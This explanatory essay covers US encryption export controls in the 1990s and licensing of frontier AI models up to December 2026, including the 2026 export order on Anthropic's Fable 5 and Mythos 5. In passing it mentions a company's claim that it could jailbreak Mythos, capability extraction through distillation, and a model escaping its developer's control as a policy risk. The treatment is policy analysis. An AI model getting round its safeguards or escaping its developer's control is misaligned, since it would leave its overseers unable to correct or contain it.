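If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 18 months, a limit on key length has to rise by two bits every three years to give users the same protection. (Fixed limits on the computation used to train AI models have a related problem.) Cheaper computing made the permitted 40-bit encryption nearly worthless. This did not in itself let strong encryption out of the country, but it made customers increasingly want it.

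### Pretty Good Privacy

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for over a year, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. People write and read programs as source code, which a computer has to translate into object code before running it. The book was printed in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so a buyer abroad could turn it back into a working program. The government did not try to stop the book. Diffie and Landau suspect this is why the case against Zimmermann collapsed, though they have no direct evidence.

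Companies could use the same gap. Network Associates, an American firm that had bought Zimmermann's company, could not export its 128-bit version of PGP. In March 1998 it announced that a Swiss company had written its own version from a book by Zimmermann that anyone could legally export. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. Network Associates had given the Swiss company no technical help and believed it had broken no law.

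### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three Americans challenged the rules on source code in court. They argued that the licence requirement violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

The State Department let Philip Karn export a book containing encryption source code, but not a diskette containing the same code. A federal district court in Washington dismissed his claim in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The court held that the government was regulating the diskette because it would help foreigners encrypt messages, not because of the ideas the code expressed, and that the restriction on speech was no greater than necessary. Karn objected that the same procedures were already available abroad, but the court treated this as a foreign policy question outside its competence. The ruling did not bind other courts. The same court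 later ordered a hearing on whether the diskette was more useful than the book for building a working encryption system.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption method, Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the code, and at first for his academic paper as well. Publishing on the internet counted as an export if foreigners could reach the site. Showing the code to a foreigner inside the United States also counted, as a "deemed export".

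Bernstein sued in 1995 and won in the district court. The government appealed, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of the three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with him. They held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, and that the licence was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy. Applications that reached the President had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. The judges gave no opinion on object code, and their reasoning left room for a licence with short deadlines and prompt court review.

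In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favour so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and then the government changed the rules. The Commerce Department told Bernstein in February 2000 that he could post his code. He continued to challenge the remaining rules, but in 2003 the district judge ruled that he no longer had standing, the legal right to bring the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

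Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department said he would need licences for the programs, but not for a textbook chapter that contained encryption code. A district court ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code was too functional to count as protected speech. The Sixth Circuit reversed this in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and held that the First Amendment does protect source code. But it left the export rules in place and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations. It also accepted that national security might outweigh Junger's right to speak.

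Of the two appeals court opinions, only Junger still stands, and it is narrower than Bernstein was. Neither covered object code, the form in which most people got their software, and lawyers now disagree about whether the same reasoning protects AI model weights.

### Clipper and key recovery

While these cases were going on, the government was trying to let encryption spread without losing its own access to messages. In 1992 AT&T announced a phone that encrypted calls with DES. The White House responded in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA encryption method. Its 80-bit key would be millions of times harder to find than a DES key, but two government agencies would each hold part of the key to every chip. An investigator with legal authority to tap a line could get both parts and decrypt the conversation.

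Almost everyone who commented in writing opposed the plan. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard. AT&T put the chip in its phone, but few others wanted it. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a device whose key the American government held.

The Clinton administration then offered companies easier exports if they built similar access into their products. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Products could have keys of any length if they included "key recovery", meaning that an approved third party kept a spare key for the authorities. Without key recovery, a company could export 56-bit products only if it promised to develop a key recovery system within two years, and its licence came up for renewal every six months so that the government could check its progress. Diffie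 and Landau note that State Department staff moved to Commerce to run the new system, which made some people doubt that much would change. The new rules also gave the Justice Department a say in export decisions.

In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, called for key recovery in products sold within the United States too. Vice President Al Gore said that this was the FBI's view and not a change in policy, and Congress never passed such a law. A year later, two months after EFF's demonstration, the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit exports, but by then many customers wanted 128-bit keys.

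### Foreign products and foreign rules

American companies complained that the controls gave business to foreign competitors. Trusted Information Systems, a security company, counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries in 1997, and a George Washington University study found over 800 from 35 countries in June 1999. At least 167 of these used strong encryption.

The counts show that foreigners knew how to write encryption software, but they are weak evidence of how good it was or how widely it was used. By 1996 Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products. The National Research Council read some of the brochures and found serious mistakes. One British program accepted a password of a single character. American programs were not necessarily better, but they had a much larger market. A government study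 in January 1996 found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any foreign maker. People could get separate encryption programs from abroad, but most wanted encryption built into their browser or word processor.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) found that few countries restricted encryption within their own borders. France was an exception. A 1990 law required people to get official permission to use encryption for secrecy, and from 1996 they could avoid this by leaving their keys with an approved third party. The government lifted restrictions on the use of 40-bit keys in 1998 and 128-bit keys in 1999, and a 2004 law removed the rest. It is unclear how many private users ever asked for permission. Like a radio receiver licence, the French rule applied to anyone with the relevant device at home, while the American controls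 mainly affected a limited number of software companies.

The United States also tried to get other exporters to adopt similar limits. In December 1998 it persuaded the 33-country Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to cover mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits. But the agreement takes effect only through each country's own laws (Koops, *Crypto Law Survey*), and some members had never restricted such exports.

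### The rules of 2000

Gore announced in September 1999 that the United States would give up most of its own limits, and new rules followed on 14 January 2000. Companies could export encryption with keys of any length to private customers in all but the seven countries the United States considered sponsors of terrorism. They still had to submit each product for a technical review, but if they heard nothing for 30 days they could start selling.

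The rules were loosest for "retail" products, which companies sold widely and did not customise. After the review, companies could sell these even to foreign governments. Other products generally still needed a licence if the customer was a government. People who published source code freely on the internet only had to notify the Commerce Department.

The review of retail products was much like the FCC's equipment authorisation for radios. It suited mass-market software better than licences for each customer, because shops and websites often did not know who was buying.

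In June 2000 the European Union decided to remove controls on encryption exports between its members and to several close partners, including the United States. This again put American companies at a disadvantage. In October the Commerce Department responded by dropping the waiting period and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to 23 countries, including all EU members.

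### Why the government gave way

Copying weakened the controls from the beginning, but it does not explain why they ended in 2000, because the encryption program PGP had been abroad since 1991. Copying probably mattered more once businesses began to use open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and change. Programmers abroad could add encryption to an open-source operating system themselves, and the government often had no single company to license.

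In 1996, American companies still dominated the market, and foreign competition was mainly a future threat. The Economic Strategy Institute predicted in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy $35–96 billion by 2002. The institute was not neutral, since it had joined a brief supporting Bernstein. But American companies had reason to worry, because they made more than half of their sales abroad.

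Online shopping and banking gave them a stronger argument, because customers needed to trust that their card numbers were safe. More than 100 companies and organisations formed a lobby against the controls in March 1998. By 1999 a bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. It might still have failed, since two of the five committees that considered it had rewritten it to allow strict controls. Gore made his announcement as the bill was heading for a vote. Diffie and Landau think the administration gave way to keep control of the rules instead of letting Congress write them. They add that Gore, who was running for president, needed support from Silicon Valley.

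The lawsuits also put pressure on the government, which had lost in the Ninth Circuit four months before the announcement. Loosening the rules on source code helped it avoid a Supreme Court ruling. But the lawsuits can't explain why it also freed finished products such as browsers, because no court had ruled that those were speech.

The government was also divided. According to Diffie and Landau, officials who had to defend the controls in public talked mostly about criminals. Policy then shifted towards what the police wanted, access to particular suspects' messages, and the intelligence agencies lost interest because they depended on collecting foreign communications in bulk. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not put strong encryption in it if they could not sell the same product abroad. This account is plausible but hard to check,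 because the agencies' discussions were largely secret.

Commercial pressure seems to best explain the timing, because it grew quickly in the late 1990s and turned a majority of the House against the controls. The government also gave up less than it appeared to, because it still required licences for many sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protected national communications networks. These were the communications it most wanted to intercept.

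### What the controls achieved

By 1991 the controls had failed to keep strong encryption from reaching foreigners, but they did much better at limiting how many people used it. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had appreciably slowed the use of encryption around the world, because American companies dominated the market and foreign ones had not filled the gap. The Council acknowledged that few people used encryption in the United States either, so some of the slow growth abroad was probably due to lack of interest.

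But the controls also weakened products used in the United States. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but its downloadable version had only 40-bit encryption because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans used the download. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers had to replace themselves if they wanted stronger encryption. Maintaining two versions was expensive, and few customers asked for better security. Netscape's 128-bit browser was on sale in the United States by February 1996, but most foreign customers could not legally buy such products until 2000, about four years later.

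This was useful to the NSA even though some encryption got past the controls. An agency that collects messages in bulk benefits from every message that is not encrypted. If only a few people use encryption, their messages also stand out as worth a closer look. The controls could therefore be useful despite a fairly high evasion rate. They did little against major foreign powers, which mostly developed their own encryption.

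In 2015, long after the rules had changed, many websites still accepted the weakened encryption, and this caused serious security problems. A browser and a website begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method. In the 1990s, the designers of this system included weak "export" options with 512-bit public keys so that exported browsers could connect to American sites.

In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could ask the website for a 512-bit key, which a bug made many browsers accept even though they had asked for a stronger one. The attacker could then break the key within hours on rented computers. The NSA's public website was vulnerable. In May researchers announced Logjam, an attack that used a design flaw to weaken another way of exchanging keys. Software companies fixed both problems largely by refusing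 weak keys. It is unclear whether anyone had used either flaw in a real attack, but the people at risk included Americans, whom the export controls were not meant to leave unprotected.

### What still needs permission

The Federal Register's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) confirms that controlled encryption still needs an export licence by default for every destination except Canada. In practice, most exporters rely on License Exception ENC, a standing exemption that works like a licence by rule.

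The conditions of License Exception ENC depend on the product. Since 2010, companies have been able to classify their less sensitive products themselves, without waiting for a review. They have to report products classified this way to the Commerce Department by 1 February each year, although mass-market products were exempt by 2024, according to Braverman and Wong (2024). More sensitive products, such as some encryption components for use in other products, need a formal classification request. The exporter can ship them to a list of favoured countries immediately but has to wait 30 days before shipping them elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC*).

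Some exports still need an individual licence, including sales of certain network equipment to some foreign governments. The exemption does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, and companies cannot use it to share controlled source code with those countries' citizens, even inside the United States.

These rules apply to much ordinary software. The law firm Thompson Hine warns its clients that an app counts as an export if people abroad can download it. The government can no longer stop most people from getting strong encryption, but it still learns something about who is selling it. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742* still required companies to send their yearly reports to the Commerce Department and to an "Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

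## Licensing of AI models, 2023 to December 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied export law, which it had used against encryption in the 1990s, to two AI models. Since 2023, the debate about AI licences had mostly been about a different system, in which developers would apply to a regulator before training or releasing a powerful model.

### The 2023 proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable AI models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that included a similar licence. The most capable models, known as "frontier" models, seemed to suit licensing because only a few companies could afford to train them.

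A government could license the computing cluster, the training run or the release of the finished model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gave an example in which Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith thought that licensing only the release would come too late for some risks, because a thief could copy the weights from a badly protected cluster during training. To keep a licence, a company would have to guard the weights, test the model for dangerous abilities and monitor its use after release. Smith acknowledged that such tests were at an early stage and that even leading developers were finding new abilities in models they had already released. This is a serious weakness in the scheme, because a regulator that can't measure a model's danger has little basis for refusing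 a licence.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied to such proposals in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so the government would have to monitor data centres for large training runs. This monitoring would get harder every year, because the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell by a factor of 44. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

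Kapoor and Narayanan's other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable models that anyone could download. It took 384 specialised chips 60 days to train, and they put the cost at under $1 million. At the rental prices they give, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour for each chip, the total is between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate is near the bottom of that range, but many companies could afford even the top. They thought licensing only the very largest training runs, as OpenAI and others had proposed, might be more feasible but would "at most, buy a few years of time".

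They also thought licences would make the industry more concentrated. If thousands of apps depended on one company's model, a single security flaw could affect them all, and that company would have great influence over what people could discuss with a chatbot. They wanted many universities, companies and charities to build and test advanced models.

Kapoor and Narayanan were probably right about costs, but a delay of a few years can still be useful. Export controls delayed strong encryption in most foreign web browsers by about four years, which helped the intelligence agencies. With AI, a delay could give software companies time to fix flaws that a new model can find, though it would help less against dangers that have no fix. Their argument is also mainly about who may train a model. A government can still control a hosted model through its provider, although this achieves less once others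 can train an equivalent model.

### The rule on model weights, January to May 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included the first American licence requirement written for AI models. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the list of controlled technology. A company would need a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had taken at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some companies from allied countries.

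The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best published one. This was sensible because there is little point in controlling the export of something anyone can download. But the rule would cover fewer closed models each time somebody published a better model. A company would also need permission to send its weights to a single customer in Brazil, although it could publish them without permission.

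Two days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The rule ended because a new government disliked it, so its history doesn't show whether officials could have enforced a licence for weights. When Commerce wanted to restrict two models a year later, it had no entry for them on its list because of the withdrawal.

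### Duties that are not licences

Most AI laws that governments have passed since 2023 do not require anyone to get permission. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. A developer that has met its obligations under these laws can release a model without waiting for approval.

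The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release. This works well enough if the company hosts the model, but if it has published the weights, only a decision before release could have prevented harm from the model.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July 2026

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 9 June it launched two versions of a newer model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that limited its use for tasks such as finding software flaws. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group.

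On Friday 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a named export. Anthropic could no longer let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone the same day. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Fable 5 had been publicly available for three days, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

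The reasons for the order are still disputed. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) collects the conflicting accounts. Another company had told officials that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get round its safeguards. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other companies' models could do the same things. At least one security researcher who had seen the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. There was also a report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had got access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this with it.

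The government's letter to Anthropic was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter did not explain what the government thought foreigners would do with the models. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued the government. In late June the government exempted some of Anthropic's partners.

On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model. In exchange, the company promised to hunt for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customers began regaining access on 1 July. The licence requirement had lasted 18 days and had worked as a ban for most of Anthropic's customers.

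The order took effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights. Officials ended access for every customer in the world by sending the company one letter, without having to find or inspect any users. The FCC never had comparable power over CB radio.

The order was meant for foreigners, but it also cut off Americans because, with a few hours' notice, Anthropic had no practical way to check the citizenship of all its users. The order therefore failed Kraakman's test of reasonable cost for gatekeepers.

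More time would have helped only partly, because many people use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their software might be sending requests to Fable 5 automatically, perhaps on behalf of foreign employees. A nationality rule would therefore have required thousands of business customers, as well as Anthropic, to check who was using the model. Such a letter would also have done little to restrict a model that people had already downloaded, and developers released more open-weight models after the order.

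### Is an answer an export?

American export law mostly deals with things that pass from one person to another, such as a machine or a file. When someone uses a hosted model, only the prompt and the answer pass between the user and the provider.

The letter described two kinds of export: sending or taking the models out of the United States, and releasing them to a foreign national. Such a release inside the United States is a "deemed export", as it was for encryption code.

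The Harvard Law Review makes a strong case that answering a prompt is neither of these. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and using a hosted model is much like renting someone else's computer.

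The government's best reply is probably to cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself had often warned that foreign laboratories such as the Chinese company DeepSeek were extracting abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can produce a working imitation, then giving a foreign laboratory access to a model may transfer much of the technology, though more slowly than sending the model file would. The government could add that Congress has long accepted the Bureau's power to decide what counts as an export, and that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology.

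A similar case in export law creates a difficulty for the government. The rules on deemed exports leave out object code, even though skilled programmers can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source code from it. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions, so it would justify limits on heavy users or particular laboratories much better than a ban on all questions from foreigners.

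To get round the problem, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a weapon on the control list. The provider does release answers to the user. But the letter named the two models and didn't specify any kind of answer, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled goods.

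The objections to the order look stronger, at least where it applies to ordinary users. The government has a better case on Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, since handing over weights probably does count as a release.

The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered all foreigners, including those from close allies. The Bureau has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters usually name particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes, and they often come before a public rule. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

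Other laws would not have been much easier to use. The Treasury already bans some cloud services for Russia under economic sanctions law, which covers a wider range of transactions. But Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify. A new entry on the export control list would have avoided some of the trouble, but the administration had given that up in May 2025.

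Legion, which had built its product on Fable 5, claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the models were informational materials. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction to stop enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent, and no judgment seems to have followed. Whether a model's answer is an export therefore remains unsettled, and the government could send the same letter again.

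### The review that companies may decline

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out licensing. It invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article by two members of Congress. It also provided that nothing in that section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

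The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of this clause. The action did contradict the clause in spirit, but the clause only prevented officials from reading a licensing power into that part of the order. They could still use their powers under other laws, and the letter relied on export law.

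On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced its next model, GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" in a public post and said the company was working with the government towards a general release. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

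In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the executive order had called for, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

The Center, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, because the government now decides when companies may release their best models and who gets them first. The administration says the framework is voluntary. The letter to Anthropic clearly created a licence requirement in the ordinary sense, since the company needed permission by law. But no law required OpenAI to ask before launching GPT-5.6, and it could have refused.

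But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor to withdraw two products, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt its business. If a company can't safely launch without approval, that approval works much like a licence. "De facto licensing" so seems a fair description of the summer of 2026, though GPT-5.6 is only one case and OpenAI may have preferred a short delay to a fight. The arrangement also depends on companies not challenging it in court, where the government might well lose. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, although a customer did sue.

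An informal system like this has most of the faults that judges and software companies found in the old encryption licences. Nobody outside the government knows what a model must do to pass or how long a decision should take, and it is unclear how a company would appeal. The Center points out that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a rival's through, or give one political party early access before an election, though it has no evidence that either has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

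Some people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in February during a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. In late August a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling did not decide whether the Commerce Department had acted from the same motives.

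It is also unclear which test the government applied. Hoefer distinguishes an incremental-risk approach, which restricts a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models don't, from a capability-based approach, which restricts any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic assumed the first approach when it argued that withholding Mythos denied an adversary very little. The argument for the second is that a government that waits for proof that an ability is new may act too late to stop it from spreading.

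The capability-based approach is easier to administer, because officials need to test only the model under review. To judge incremental risk, they have to know what every other model can do. But the capability-based approach would cover far more models, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, under agreements with the main developers. In June, though, no published standard linked a test result to a restriction.

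### Bills in Congress

None of the federal bills on frontier AI had become law by early December 2026. Many of them would give the government clear power to stop a dangerous model, but few would require developers to get permission first.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 comes close to a licence because it would require developers of certain advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the penalty for releasing a system without complying would be at least $1 million a day. This would matter even to a large company, because the fine would grow for as long as the system stayed available.

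In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines protection as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Regulators would find this hard to apply because they would have to weigh everyday benefits for millions of people against a small and very uncertain chance of disaster.

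In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and give federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

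Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban superintelligent AI rather than license it. According to the magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development.

Politico published Anthropic's own proposal on 16 October. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report any such risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long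 as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That is true if the government can lawfully send more letters like the one in June, which had no threshold. But if a court would reject such a letter, a narrow power with a firm legal basis might be more useful than a broad one without it. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem, because a model's weights can spread long before anyone uses them to cause harm, and by the time the harm is imminent it may be too late to withdraw them.

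Two stronger proposals appeared in the first days of December. On 2 December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which they had outlined in November. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs' words (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). She called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

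Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licence, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. They note that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI draft and a revised FRONTIER Act would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

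| Proposal | Date | Main duty on developers | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 2025 | Take part in federal testing before release | Penalty of at least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026, later revised | Independent audits and transparency reports | Power to block dangerous models |
| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | Periodic independent evaluations | Power to block, but only for large and imminent risks |
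| SAFE AI Act (draft) | December 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Emergency authority |
| MONITOR Act | December 2026 | Get approval before release | Refusing approval |

All of these would be easiest to enforce against a few large American companies that host their own models. Approval before release would also cover a company that planned to publish its weights, if the company was within reach of American law and applied for approval.

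The administration has acted without waiting for Congress. By 4 December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

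## How fast AI capabilities reach consumer hardware

Less than five months after Anthropic launched Fable 5, anyone could download a model that scored higher on a general index of AI performance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had already passed Fable 5's score when its weights became public on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, which roughly matched Fable 5, followed on 1 December.

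But few people who downloaded Ergo could run it. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), far more than an ordinary home computer can hold.

The capability lag is the time between the best model reaching a level of performance and a more accessible model matching it. There are two such lags, though people often quote a single figure. One is the time the best open-weight model of any size takes to match the best closed model, and the other is the time the best model that fits on a device people own takes to do so. The second lag is at least as long as the first, because the models people run at home are themselves open-weight.

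### What fits in memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. On a gaming computer, this is the memory on the graphics card. The weights take up

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters needs 16 GB and fits on a 32 GB gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, but one with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB, more than the card can hold.

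| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each | 32 GB cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 1 |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 16 |

A card also has to hold the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has read and written. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allowed about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model works with) and 2 GB for software. That leaves about 23 GB of the 32 GB for weights. In practice a 4-bit model takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter, so Epoch put the limit at roughly 40 billion parameters.

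Better hardware raises this limit. The previous top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had 24 GB of memory, and Epoch put its limit at 28 billion parameters. The newer card has a third more memory but holds over 40 per cent more parameters, because the cache and the software take up the same amount of memory on both.

Compression also lets consumer hardware run larger models. Developers usually publish weights at 16 or 8 bits per parameter, and users can round them to 4 bits with a fairly small loss of quality. Rounding much further does more damage and would still leave the largest models too big for consumer hardware, since a trillion parameters at one bit each need 125 GB. Users can also keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory, but the model then runs much more slowly. Some models use only a few of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but saves no memory, because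 the next token may need different ones.

Distillation improves the models that fit within a given amount of memory. In January 2025 DeepSeek used answers from its large R1 model to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series. Alibaba's own version had scored 47 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, according to Epoch AI's data. DeepSeek's version scored 62 per cent and needed no more memory. By the end of May, DeepSeek had a distilled model with 8 billion parameters that scored 61 per cent. Stored at 4 bits each, its weights would fit on many laptops.

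If Anthropic is right that distilling American models has helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier, the lag also depends on how well companies can prevent distillation. But Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it isn't a neutral source.

### The lag to a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. To estimate the lag, Epoch fitted straight lines to scores over time, one for the best models under its size limits and one for the best models overall, and took the average distance between the lines.

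| Measure | What it captures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Combined score on many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three figures agree closely, but they are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. The lag was much longer when measured by users' preferences, although the small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

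Epoch AI has not published a newer figure for consumer hardware than the one in its August 2025 study, which is still the only study of home devices in *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch's work on the subject up to late October 2026. Nobody else seems to have made a comparable measurement.

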